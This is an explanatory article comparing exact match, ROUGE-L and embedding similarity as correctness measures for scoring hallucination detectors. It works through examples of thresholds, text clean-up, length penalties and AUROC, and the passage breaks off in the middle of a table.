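# Choosing a correctness measure for hallucination detection benchmarks: exact match, ROUGE-L and embedding similarity compared

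## How a hallucination detection benchmark is scored

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It usually answers factual questions fluently, but some of its answers are false. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score, and a higher score should mean that the answer is more likely to be false. A system with a good detector could warn its user, look the matter up or decline to answer.

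Researchers test a hallucination detector on a benchmark, which is a set of questions with known answers. To score the detector, they need to know which of the model's answers were wrong. There are usually thousands of answers, so a program compares each one with the dataset's reference answer, using a rule called the correctness measure. Three automatic measures are common: exact match checks whether the two strings are identical after light clean-up, ROUGE-L counts shared words in the same order, and embedding similarity compares vectors that a neural network produces from the two texts. Some researchers instead show the question and both answers to a second language model, called a model judge, and have it decide whether the answer is correct. Researchers treat the results of the chosen measure as the truth when they score the detector, so its score depends on that choice.

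### One question from start to finish

*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes about a dozen worked examples from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. In one, the question is what the German princes who chose the Holy Roman emperor were called. The reference answer is "prince-electors", and the model's answer was "electors".

The benchmark first scores the answer for correctness. ROUGE-L splits the reference at the hyphen into two words, finds one of them in the answer, and returns about 0.67 out of 1. The benchmark then compares this score with a threshold, the minimum needed to pass. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for ROUGE-L, so this answer is labeled "correct". Exact match would label the same answer "hallucinated" because it differs from the reference.

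The detector scores the answer separately, without access to the reference answer. Many detectors sample extra answers to the same question and measure how much they vary. In this example, the extra samples all repeated "electors", and every detector gave a score on the confident side. The researchers repeat the labeling and scoring for each question in the dataset. They then use a summary statistic, nearly always AUROC, to measure how well the detector scores predict the labels.

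Researchers choose the threshold, and their choice changes many labels. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) labelled one set of trivia answers from a 30-billion-parameter model in several ways. They counted 50.6% of the answers as correct when they required a ROUGE-L score above 0.3, 45.6% when they required a score above 0.5, and 39.4% when they required an exact match.

The labeled answer can also be different from the answers the detector reads. In another case in *INSIDE*, the question asks for the second book in a fantasy series, and the reference is "The Magician". The model's main answer named the first book and was wrong, but two of the ten samples said "the magician", which is right. A detector that measures variation among samples scores the question as a whole, but the benchmark evaluates that score against the label of one answer.

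### What counts as a hallucination, and what happens to refusals

These benchmarks count any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this groups together errors with different causes. They single out confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. A model makes a different kind of mistake when it consistently repeats a popular misconception it has learned, or when its reasoning fails systematically.

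The label "hallucinated" covers all of these. Farquhar and colleagues built their detector for confabulations but scored it on every wrong answer, so they describe their results as a lower bound on how well it finds confabulations. A lucky guess, meanwhile, gets the label "correct". When LLaMA-7B was asked who said "have you no sense of decency", its main answer, Joseph Nye Welch, was right, but only five of the ten samples named Welch. Four named Joseph McCarthy and one named Stalin. A detector that flags this answer has arguably detected a real problem, but the benchmark counts the flag as an error.

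The definition also leaves out other errors that people call hallucinations, such as a summary that contradicts its source document, or a long text in which only some claims are true. To test biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had to split the text into 150 claims and label each by hand; 45 were wrong. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extends the standard procedure to summaries, computer code and calls to software tools across 17 datasets, but still gives each response a single label.

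Refusals are hard to score with only two labels. A string comparison counts "I don't know" as a hallucination because it shares no words with the reference answer "Montreal Canadiens". A judge that can only answer yes or no to whether two answers mean the same thing should also count it as one, if it follows its instructions. Li and colleagues add a third label. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, can mark an answer as an abstention when the model explicitly answers that it does not know, and they exclude abstentions from the AUROC.

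Farquhar and colleagues instead adjusted the detector score. In the biography test, if more than half of the sampled answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", they set the uncertainty to its maximum. Without this rule, a detector that measures disagreement would give ten identical refusals a low uncertainty score, as if the model were sure of its facts. They needed the rule for GPT-4, which often refused, but rarely saw refusals from the smaller open models in their other tests. For a model that declines often, the way refusals are handled could matter quite a bit, because dropping them probably also drops many of the questions on which the model knew least.

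### The detectors that recur

Perplexity needs only the answer itself. It averages, over the tokens, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each one, so a low value means that the model assigned its own words a high probability. "Electors" scored 0.361, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.70. (Strictly speaking, perplexity is the exponential of this average, and Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compute it that way. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the two versions get the same grade.)

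Length-normalised entropy applies the same calculation to several sampled answers and averages the results. The calculation divides by the number of tokens because each added token lowers the probability of the whole sequence. Without this division, long answers would look uncertain merely because of their length.

Lexical similarity measures how much the samples overlap in wording, without using their probabilities. It averages ROUGE-L over all pairs of samples, which is 45 pairs for ten samples. High values mean agreement, so the detector score is the negative of this average. An experiment can therefore use ROUGE-L both in the detector and as the correctness measure.

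Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning. It groups answers that imply each other, as judged by a language model, adds up the probabilities within each group, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Ordinary entropy treats these as three different answers and is 0.94, while semantic entropy merges the first two and is 0.33.

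Chen and colleagues propose EigenScore in *INSIDE*. The method takes the model's internal vector for each of ten sampled answers, computes the covariance matrix of those vectors, and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues. Similar answers give eigenvalues near zero and hence a low score. A constant of 0.001 is added to keep the logarithms finite, so when all ten answers are identical, nine eigenvalues equal 0.001 and the score is about −2.63.

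### AUROC by counting pairs

AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Counting pairs gives the same number and is easier to follow. Pair every hallucinated answer with every correct one. The detector wins a pair if the hallucinated answer has the higher score, and a tie counts as half a win. Then

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ (number of hallucinated answers × number of correct answers).

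This is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector reaches 1, a coin toss gets 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 points the wrong way. (Kuhn and colleagues have "correct" and "incorrect" the wrong way round in their sentence defining AUROC. Taken literally, it would give a perfect detector a score of 0, while they themselves say that perfect is 1.)

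Here are five of the cases from *INSIDE*, with the labels that ROUGE-L gives at a threshold of 0.5.

| Question, shortened | Reference answer | Model's answer | Label | Perplexity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princes who chose the Holy Roman emperor | prince-electors | electors | correct | 0.361 | −2.63 |
| Who said "have you no sense of decency" | Joseph Nye Welch | Joseph Nye Welch | correct | 0.666 | −1.85 |
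| Team with the most Stanley Cups | Montreal Canadiens | the detroit red wings | hallucinated | 0.366 | −2.63 |
| Who said "I will not go quietly into the night" | Welsh poet Dylan Thomas | douglas macarthur | hallucinated | 0.502 | −1.61 |
| Body part with the largest share of the motor cortex | face | the hand | hallucinated | 1.41 | −1.69 |

Two correct answers and three hallucinated ones make six pairs. On perplexity, "Electors" (0.361) scores below all three hallucinated answers, which gives three wins, though it is only 0.005 below the Red Wings answer. The Welch answer (0.666) scores below "the hand" but above the other two, which gives one more win. Four wins out of six give an AUROC of 0.67.

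For EigenScore, "electors" ties with the Red Wings answer and beats the other two, earning 2.5 points. Welch loses to the Red Wings answer and beats the other two, earning 2. The total is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. All 1.5 lost points come from the Red Wings answer, an error that is not a confabulation. The model gave the same wrong team in every sample, so there was no disagreement for EigenScore to measure.

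Exact match labels "Electors" a hallucination, so the same five answers now include one correct answer and four hallucinated ones, which makes four pairs. Perplexity ranks only one of these pairs correctly and drops to 0.25, while EigenScore ranks two correctly and drops to 0.5. The model's answers and the detector scores have not changed. These figures don't measure how good either detector is, because one label in five carries far too much weight and Chen and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations. In a real dataset, which has thousands of questions and typically millions of pairs, one label hardly matters, but a correctness measure that repeatedly makes the same mistake can affect the result.

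### The datasets and the length of their answers

Hallucination detection benchmarks often use TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and CoQA. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, which the model normally answers from memory, and its reference answers are mostly one or two words. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google and that a person could answer without a particular source text. SQuAD tests reading comprehension by pairing each question with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. Its version 2.0 added questions that the passage doesn't answer, but Chen and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues both leave those out. CoQA also supplies a passage, but its questions follow one another as in a conversation. The versions that Chen and colleagues used range from 3,610 questions (Natural Questions, the parent of NQ-Open) to 9,960 (TriviaQA).

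Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that most reference answers in the usual question-answering datasets have only one or two words. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the length of the reference answers in CoQA and SQuAD when they describe them as relatively long. CoQA does mix short answers with longer ones, as Kuhn and colleagues note, which makes it less suited to strict string comparison.

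The same dataset can be used for different tasks. Chen and colleagues treat SQuAD as an open-book task, in which the model is given the passage. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages because the models got too few questions wrong with them to study. They also asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", and the answers averaged 96 characters. A sentence of that length has a low overlap score against a one-word reference even when it is correct, so they used GPT-4 to judge these answers instead of word overlap.

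### What well-known papers used

Ielanskyi and colleagues list the correctness measures used in eleven papers that tested detectors or similar uncertainty methods on question answering. Five papers used a measure from the ROUGE family, five used a model judge, and one used only F1, a word-overlap score that ignores word order. Two of the five papers that used a model judge also used F1. The table below covers the most relevant of these papers and adds *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), which scored the same detectors using both ROUGE and model-judge labels.

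| Work | Main labels | Further labels, as a check or for other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | ROUGE-L above 0.5; ROUGE-1 (single shared words); exact match |
| Chen and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.5; embedding similarity above 0.9 | ROUGE-L at 0.3 and 0.7; embedding similarity at 0.7 and 0.8; exact match |
| Farquhar and colleagues | GPT-4 as judge, for sentence-length answers | F1 above 0.5, for short phrases |
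| *The Illusion of Progress* | ROUGE and a model judge, side by side | – |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini as judge, with abstention as a third label | – |

Two of these rows may differ from what later papers report. In their overview of past practice, Santilli and colleagues give a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5 for Kuhn and colleagues and an F1 threshold of 0.3 for Farquhar and colleagues, but the original papers have 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. Ielanskyi and colleagues list only a judge for Farquhar and colleagues. Santilli and colleagues correctly list both F1 and a judge, since the measure changed with the length of the answers. To reproduce one of these results, it is better to take the threshold from the original paper, or ideally from its code.

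## Exact match

Exact match costs almost nothing to compute, and anyone who runs the same script gets the same labels. Without any clean-up, it would reject "Paris." when the reference is "Paris". Most researchers clean up both strings with the recipe of *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name. *Rank4Gen* (2026), which is about choosing documents for a model to read, gives the steps in order:

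1. Convert the answer and the references to lower case.
2. Delete all punctuation.
3. Delete "a", "an" and "the" wherever they stand as separate words.
4. Reduce every run of spaces to a single space.

The program then compares the cleaned answer with each cleaned reference. In SQuAD, an answer is correct if it matches any of them. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) applies the same rule to TriviaQA's aliases (alternative names for the same answer). *Rank4Gen* averages over the references instead, so an answer that matches one of four accepted names scores 0.25. A detection benchmark must label each answer correct or incorrect, so it should accept a match with any reference.

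The clean-up can erase differences that matter. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), an Indonesian benchmark on clinical nutrition, found that step 3 deletes the "A" in "vitamin A", so "vitamin" counts as an exact match for "vitamin A". Of its 911 reference answers, 67 contain a separate "a", and its developers plan to drop the step. Step 2 turns "2.5" into "25" and "-5" into "5". Some answers become empty, such as the name of the band The The. *SAGE-QA* (2026), which includes questions that have no answer, therefore cleans the text only after checking whether the model declined to answer.

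### Strict, normalised and contained

People use at least three versions of the rule. Strict matching compares the raw strings. Normalised matching, the version above, also accepts answers that differ from a reference only in capitals, punctuation, articles or spacing. Contained matching accepts any answer that contains the reference, so "The capital of France is Paris" passes when the reference is "Paris".

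*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used contained matching for chat models because the models' answers were too long for an exact match. Contained matching can accept wrong answers that include the reference string. "It was not Paris" passes when the reference is "Paris", and a plain search for "ten" will find it in "often". *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on hallucination detection, points out that a model reasoning step by step may mention the right answer before giving a wrong one. Contained matching also still rejects "September 8, 2010" when the reference is "8 September 2010".

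Another option is to have the model write its final answer after a marker such as "Answer:" and compare only the text that follows. *BOS Summary* (2026) does this for step-by-step outputs, and *Rank4Gen* cuts at the last marker in case the output contains several. This keeps reasoning text out of the comparison if the model uses the marker.

### Five rejected answers

Exact match would reject "electors" and several other answers among the worked examples of Chen and colleagues. Here are five of them, after clean-up.

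| Question, shortened | Reference | Answer | Is the rejection fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princes who chose the Holy Roman emperor | princeelectors | electors | No |
| From whom the United States won independence | british empire | britain | No |
| A good that can be used in place of another good | substitute good | substitute | No |
| When they stopped saying mass in Latin | from 1967 onwards | 1969 | Arguably |
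| Where the body best absorbs iron | in duodenum | in small intestine | Arguably |

"Electors" and "substitute" each leave out a word that the question supplies, since the first question mentions princes and the second asks for a good. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from SQuAD, in which "secondary school" means the same as "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which teachers are retiring. Exact match can't account for this because it doesn't use the question. "Britain" is another name for the same opponent, which a longer list of aliases could cover.

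The other two are harder to judge. The duodenum is the first part of the small intestine, so the model's answer is true but less precise, and the question asks where iron is *best* absorbed. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, would probably have accepted it, since they counted both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" as right answers to a question about where a football game takes place. The answer "1969" is a different year from the reference, but the change from Latin was gradual and the Pope issued the new missal in 1969, so a grader with a search engine might accept it. Judging by the marks printed beside the detector scores, Chen and colleagues counted the first three answers as correct and these two as hallucinated.

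Strict, normalised and contained matching all reject all five answers. Contained matching doesn't help because these answers are shorter than their references or worded differently. Reversing it to accept any answer that appears inside the reference would accept "electors" and "substitute", but it would also wrongly accept "rain" for "infrequent rain". That example comes from Bulian and colleagues, where the question asks what weather is typical of Southern California.

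### Why most of the errors are wrong rejections

Normalised matching accepts a wrong answer only if its normalised form is identical to that of a reference answer. This can happen when normalisation removes the difference between them or when the reference itself is wrong. In NQ-Open, for example, the reference answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico is "K'iche", but Kamalloo and colleagues give "Mestizos" as the right answer. A far more common error is rejecting a right answer, which happens whenever its wording isn't on the reference list.

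Measuring both kinds of error requires grading the accepted answers as well as the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues did this for five systems, using 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They graded the answers themselves, against the reference even where it was factually wrong. On Natural Questions, string matching wrongly accepted 1.1% of all answers and wrongly rejected 14.7%. About 98% of the answers labelled correct were therefore correct, but only about 65% of those labelled hallucinated were wrong. Four of the five systems were chat or instruction-following models scored by contained matching, so the strict rule would have rejected even more right answers.

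#### The list of accepted answers

Even when people answer a question from the same passage, their answers often don't match exactly. Each question in SQuAD's test set has at least three human answers. The second answer, treated as a prediction, exactly matched one of the others 77.0% of the time. Most mismatches occurred because one answer included inessential words that the other left out, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

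Longer lists of accepted answers help most when the answers are names. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, added aliases from Wikipedia for TriviaQA and from Freebase, a database of facts, for Natural Questions and SQuAD, so that "Tim Cook" could match "Timothy Donald Cook". The average TriviaQA question went from one accepted answer to 14, and the measured accuracy of the same system rose from 49.9% to 54.7%. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on Natural Questions and by 0.7 on SQuAD. Si and colleagues then checked 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset and judged all 50 correct for TriviaQA, 48 for Natural Questions and 47 for SQuAD.

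So the extra aliases rarely cause a wrong answer to be accepted, but they can. One SQuAD question asks for the nickname of Everton football club, which is "the people's club". The database lists "Everton F. C." as an alias of that nickname, so the club's own name would be accepted as the answer. Aliases also help little with answers that aren't names, such as dates and descriptions.

Asking more people for reference answers doesn't solve the problem either. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber et al., 2021) describes a contest in which five people annotated each question and three raters later graded the systems' answers. Microsoft's system scored 54.0% by exact match, but the raters judged 65.8% of its answers definitely correct. Among systems under 500 megabytes, one team led another by 33.4% to 32.1% on exact match but trailed it by 39.4% to 42.2% in the raters' grading.

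Kamalloo and colleagues also used a dataset of 444 news questions whose reference answers are search patterns that each cover several wordings. Pattern matching still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average compared with human grading.

#### Phrases and sentences

The form of the model's answer can matter more than the list of reference answers. Kamalloo and colleagues put 301 questions from NQ-Open to 12 systems and collected 1,490 different answers. Two of the researchers graded each answer with access to a search engine, but without knowing which system had produced it. They disagreed on 202 answers, which a third person settled.

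InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, was tested with two prompts. Given only the question, it tended to write long statements and scored 12.6% under exact match. When the prompt also included 64 sample questions with short answers, it scored 33.9%. Human graders gave the two versions 71.4% and 75.8%, so most of the 21-point difference under exact match came from the form of the answers rather than their correctness. The version with sample answers ranked eleventh of 12 by exact match and first by human grading.

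The next table compares string matching with human grading in three of these studies. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of answers rejected by string matching that people considered right. Its first five values are based on the assumption that every matching answer was right, because Bulian and colleagues graded only the answers that failed to match, and Kamalloo and colleagues added to the list of accepted answers but never removed any.

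| System and dataset | Form of the answers | String match | People | Rejected answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luke, SQuAD (Bulian and colleagues) | phrase copied from the passage | 89.8% | 96.8% | 68% |
| BiDAF, SQuAD (Bulian and colleagues) | phrase copied from the passage | 71.6% | 83.3% | 41% |
| DPR, NQ-Open (Kamalloo and colleagues) | phrase copied from a retrieved passage | 45.9% | 58.8% | 24% |
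| InstructGPT with sample answers, NQ-Open (Kamalloo and colleagues) | prompted to be short | 33.9% | 75.8% | 63% |
| InstructGPT without them, NQ-Open (Kamalloo and colleagues) | long statements | 12.6% | 71.4% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4, Natural Questions (Wang and colleagues) | free text, contained matching | 61.8% | 78.8% | 45% |
| ChatGPT-4, TriviaQA (Wang and colleagues) | free text, contained matching | 82.1% | 90.2% | 47% |

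An accuracy of 12.6% is suspiciously low for a capable model, but the first row is perhaps more worrying. Luke's measured accuracy is only seven points too low, yet Luke made so few real mistakes that about two thirds of the answers labelled hallucinated were right. All of these systems date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the arithmetic still applies to newer models. If a model rarely errs on a dataset, right answers can make up a large share of the "hallucinated" class even when the rate of wrong rejections is small.

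Contained matching would fix only some of these errors. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 right answers that exact match had rejected. Only 10.1% were explanations that contained the reference, and another 11.4% added or dropped a few words, which contained matching would sometimes accept. Another 20.6% answered questions with many possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly. In 15.0%, the answer was more or less specific than the reference, and in about 14%, the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong.

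### Where exact match is the right measure

Exact match works well when a right answer can take only one form. In one of the two question sets in *Quasar* (2017), every answer comes from a fixed list of entities, so scoring is straightforward. The other set allows free-text answers, and there exact match marked human testers wrong for entering "0" instead of "zero".

Exact match is most clearly suited to multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one of a few letters. The program should extract the letter and compare it strictly, because the usual clean-up deletes articles and would turn the answer "A" into an empty string, which a model that returned nothing would match. Strict comparison gives the right label but doesn't show whether the model knew the answer or guessed it. LLaMA 2, for example, got 15.4% of the questions right in Bhatnagar and colleagues' test on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice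 exam with up to ten options per question. Guessing would get about 10%, so many of its correct answers may have been lucky.

Numbers are better compared as values than as strings. The scoring program should read "1,000" and "1000" as the same number, keep decimal points and minus signs, and convert units where the question leaves them open. Bulian and colleagues found a case where the reference was "50–140 cm" and the system answered "0.5–1.4 m", which is the same range. Approximate quantities also need a tolerance, which the researcher has to choose. Because two different programs can both be right, computer code is better checked by running it on test cases, which is just as mechanical as comparing strings.

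## ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L gives partial credit for shared words, so the researcher has to decide how much credit makes an answer correct.

### From shared words to a score

The calculation starts with the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. The words don't have to be adjacent. For example, the longest common subsequence of "the British Empire" and "the Roman Empire" is "the Empire".

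Let L be the number of words in that shared sequence, m the number of words in the reference and n the number in the answer. Then

- precision = L ÷ n
- recall = L ÷ m
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2L ÷ (m + n)

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) defines ROUGE-L with an adjustable weight between precision and recall. Most researchers who test detectors use F1, which weights the two equally. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts.

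Word order has some effect on ROUGE-L scores. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, whereas a measure that ignores word order would score them equally. But 0.5 is still high for a sentence that reverses the roles.

Here are the five answers that exact match rejected, with hyphens split and articles kept.

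| Reference | Answer | Shared sequence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prince-electors | electors | electors | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| the British Empire | britain | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a substitute good | substitute | substitute | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| from 1967 onwards | 1969 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in the duodenum | in the small intestine | in the | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Chen and colleagues require a score larger than 0.5, so "electors" and "in the small intestine" pass. Exact match had unfairly rejected three of these answers, and ROUGE-L rescues only one of them. (Chen and colleagues' own marks treat "britain" as correct. ROUGE-L gives it 0, so they probably used another measure or their own judgement for those illustrations.)

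The answer "in the small intestine" passes only because it shares the words "in the" with the reference answer, "in the duodenum". Two of the model's ten sampled answers to the same question were "in the liver", which is wrong but passes with a score of 0.67. The correct answer "duodenum" would score 0.5 and fail.

Removing the articles first would help here, but it has side effects. With the SQuAD clean-up, "in the small intestine" drops to 0.4 and fails, while "substitute" rises to 0.67 and passes. "Electors" drops to 0 because deleting the hyphen turns the reference into the single word "princeelectors". The clean-up therefore changes three of the five labels at the same threshold, so reporting only "ROUGE-L above 0.5" doesn't fully specify the labels.

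### How longer answers lose credit

Suppose an answer contains the whole reference, in order, plus some other words. Then L equals m, recall is 1, and

F1 = 2m ÷ (n + m).

Each extra word in an answer increases its word count, n, and lowers the score, whether or not the extra words are true. For a one-word reference, the score of an answer containing that word is 2 ÷ (n + 1), which is 0.33 for a five-word answer and 0.29 for a six-word answer. Kuhn and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it scores above 0.3, so a right answer of six or more words fails when the reference is one word.

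*The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with "1813" as the reference answer. The model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the answer's 12 words matches the reference, so the score is 2 ÷ 13, or about 0.15. If the question had been about the author, the same sentence would have scored 0.29 against "Jane Austen" and still failed.

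Rearranging the formula gives the maximum length of an answer that can pass. At a threshold t, the answer must have fewer than m × (2 ÷ t − 1) words, where m is the number of words in the reference. This limit is 5.67 times the length of the reference at a threshold of 0.3, 3 times at 0.5 and 1.86 times at 0.7.

| Words in the reference | Longest passing answer, above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
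|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 28 | 14 | 9 |

These are upper limits because they assume that the answer repeats the whole reference. They also explain why answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3 in *The Illusion of Progress*. A 100-word answer could reach 0.3 only if the reference had at least 18 words, and references in these datasets are almost never that long.

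Two studies show how much wordiness can lower the F1 score that ignores word order. Lin points out that ROUGE-L can never exceed that score, so its penalty is at least as large. Adlakha and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, had people grade 1,200 answers and found 448 that were right but scored 0.3 or less. About 61% of these were simply more elaborate than the reference. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), changing only the answer prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's average F1 on questions about long conversations from 18.7% to 52.9%. The researchers attribute the whole difference to wordiness, though the new prompt could also have changed some of the facts in the answers.

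A lower threshold can accept more correct answers, but it can also accept wrong ones that share only an article with the reference. Santilli and colleagues included 0.1 among the thresholds they tested, which allows up to 18 words for a one-word reference and would accept the *Pride and Prejudice* answer. In the earlier case with the reference "The Magician", the model named the wrong book in nine words. Its answer shares only "the" with the reference but scores 0.18, which is higher than the score of the correct answer about *Pride and Prejudice*, so no single threshold can label both correctly.

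ROUGE-L's labelling errors depend on length, so they can make a detector look better than it is when its score also depends on length.

### Wrong answers that share words

*The Illusion of Progress* also has an example of the opposite error. The question is how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* had, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes". One of the two words in each answer matches, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.5. The number is wrong, but the answer counts as correct at a threshold of 0.3.

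Names and dates cause the same problem. "Joseph McCarthy" scores 0.4 against "Joseph Nye Welch" because they share a first name, so it would also pass a threshold of 0.3. Against "8 September 2010", the wrong date "8 September 2011" and the correct date in American order, "September 8, 2010", both score 0.67. Any threshold high enough to reject the wrong date would therefore reject the correct one too.

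These wrong acceptances also occur with real model answers. When *The Illusion of Progress* tested Llama 3.1 on SQuAD questions with five sample answers in the prompt, ROUGE-L labelled 22.0% of the answers correct and a model judge only 18.3%. The judge therefore rejected about one in six of the answers that ROUGE-L accepted, or more if ROUGE-L rejected any that the judge accepted.

#### "Greater than" or "at least"

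F1 is exactly 0.5 when the reference and the answer together have four times as many words as they share. This happens easily with short answers, for example when the two share one word and have four in total. If they have no more than four words in total, the only possible scores are 0, 0.5, 0.67 and 1.

For such pairs, "greater than 0.3" and "at least 0.5" give identical labels, while "at least 0.5" and "greater than 0.5" can give different ones. The choice of comparison sign may therefore matter more than the threshold value. Kuhn et al. and Chen et al. both use "larger than", so reproducing their work with "at least" would change the label of every answer that scores exactly at the threshold.

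Neither "at least 0.5" nor "greater than 0.5" is clearly the better threshold. The correct answers "substitute" and "duodenum" score exactly 0.5, but so does the wrong answer "23 episodes", so the first rule accepts all three and the second rejects all three. "A hand" against "the hand" also scores 0.5. Exact match accepts it once the usual clean-up removes the articles, while "greater than 0.5" rejects it, so ROUGE-L isn't always the more lenient measure.

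#### What testing several thresholds can show

Because researchers choose the threshold, many repeat their tests at several values. When Chen and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.7 for LLaMA-7B on CoQA, EigenScore's AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.835 and perplexity's from 0.652 to 0.681. EigenScore led at every threshold, but its lead over perplexity grew from 0.112 to 0.154. *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) varied the threshold from 0.1 to 1.0. Its own detector's AUROC generally rose with the threshold, while most others' fell. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, also tested several ROUGE-L thresholds, and its detector beat its rivals at all of them.

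This shows that the winner doesn't depend on one arbitrary threshold. It is weaker evidence that the winner is good at finding false answers, because every F1 threshold carries the same length penalty. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest that their lead might grow with better correctness checking, since a higher threshold is stricter, but it is stricter about length and wording as well as facts. At a threshold of 0.7, the answer "in 1813" is marked wrong if the reference answer is "1813".

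### The recall version

Recall, L ÷ m, doesn't depend on the length of the answer. Santilli and colleagues tested it with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains every word of the reference in the right order. The sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* passes with a score of 1. "23 episodes" fails with 0.5, and "in the small intestine" and "in the liver" both fail with 0.67.

ROUGE-L is similar to the contained matching described under exact match, but it compares whole words, so it doesn't find "ten" inside "often". It also allows gaps, so it finds "New York" in "a new bridge in York".

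The main weakness of ROUGE-L recall is that an answer can pass by naming several candidates. Suppose a model is asked who said "have you no sense of decency" and replies "Joseph McCarthy, Joseph Stalin or Joseph Nye Welch". Recall is 1 because the reply contains the correct answer, "Joseph Nye Welch". The F1 version penalizes the extra names and gives the reply 0.55. Recall also ignores negation, as contained matching does.

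Recall penalizes answers that are shorter than the reference. All five answers in the table above fail at a threshold of 1, including "electors" and "substitute", and "duodenum" alone would score only 0.33. F1 mostly penalizes models unfairly for saying too much, while strict recall does so for leaving out a word the question already supplied. Recall is usually the less harmful choice for models that answer in full sentences, provided they give a single answer.

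Both versions of ROUGE-L are unreliable when the right answer is a list. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) presents a benchmark of such questions, with three to ten items per answer. One reference lists three Bruno Mars songs, "The Lazy Song", "Treasure" and "Finesse (Remix)". If a model gives the right songs but puts "The Lazy Song" last, the longest shared sequence is three of six words, and both F1 and recall are 0.5. A model that answers "The Lazy Song", "Treasure" and "Grenade" has one song wrong and one missing, yet it scores higher, with an F1 of 0.73 and a recall of 0.67. The main measure in *ListQA* uses word overlap only to pair each item with its most likely counterpart in the reference, and a model judge then grades the pairs. The paper also reports a cheaper version that scores the pairs with ROUGE, but describes it as less discriminating.

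### From summaries to chat models

Lin developed ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) to score summaries automatically, because grading the summaries of one large evaluation by hand would have taken over 3,000 hours. The Document Understanding Conference evaluations of that period used only the recall part of ROUGE-L. Their tasks set the length of the summaries in advance, at 10 or 100 words for example, so a system had little room to gain recall by writing more.

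Lin checked the measure by comparing each system's average ROUGE score with its average score from human judges. ROUGE-L's correlation with the human scores was 0.96 to 0.97 for summaries of about 10 words, but only 0.49 to 0.65 for 100-word summaries of several documents. Even the high correlations don't support the way detection benchmarks use ROUGE-L, because a benchmark turns each individual score into a label. An average over hundreds of summaries can rank systems well even when many of the individual scores are inaccurate. Lin's judges also graded how much of a human summary's content the system had covered, which is different from judging whether an answer is true.

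Word overlap worked tolerably for question answering as long as researchers trained and tested systems on the same dataset. As Santilli and colleagues note, such a system learns the style of the reference answers along with the facts, so its correct answers are about as long as the references. Adlakha and colleagues compared one such system, FiD, with the instruction-following version of Llama 2 on Natural Questions, giving both access to retrieved passages.

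| System | Exact match | F1, order ignored | Recall, order ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
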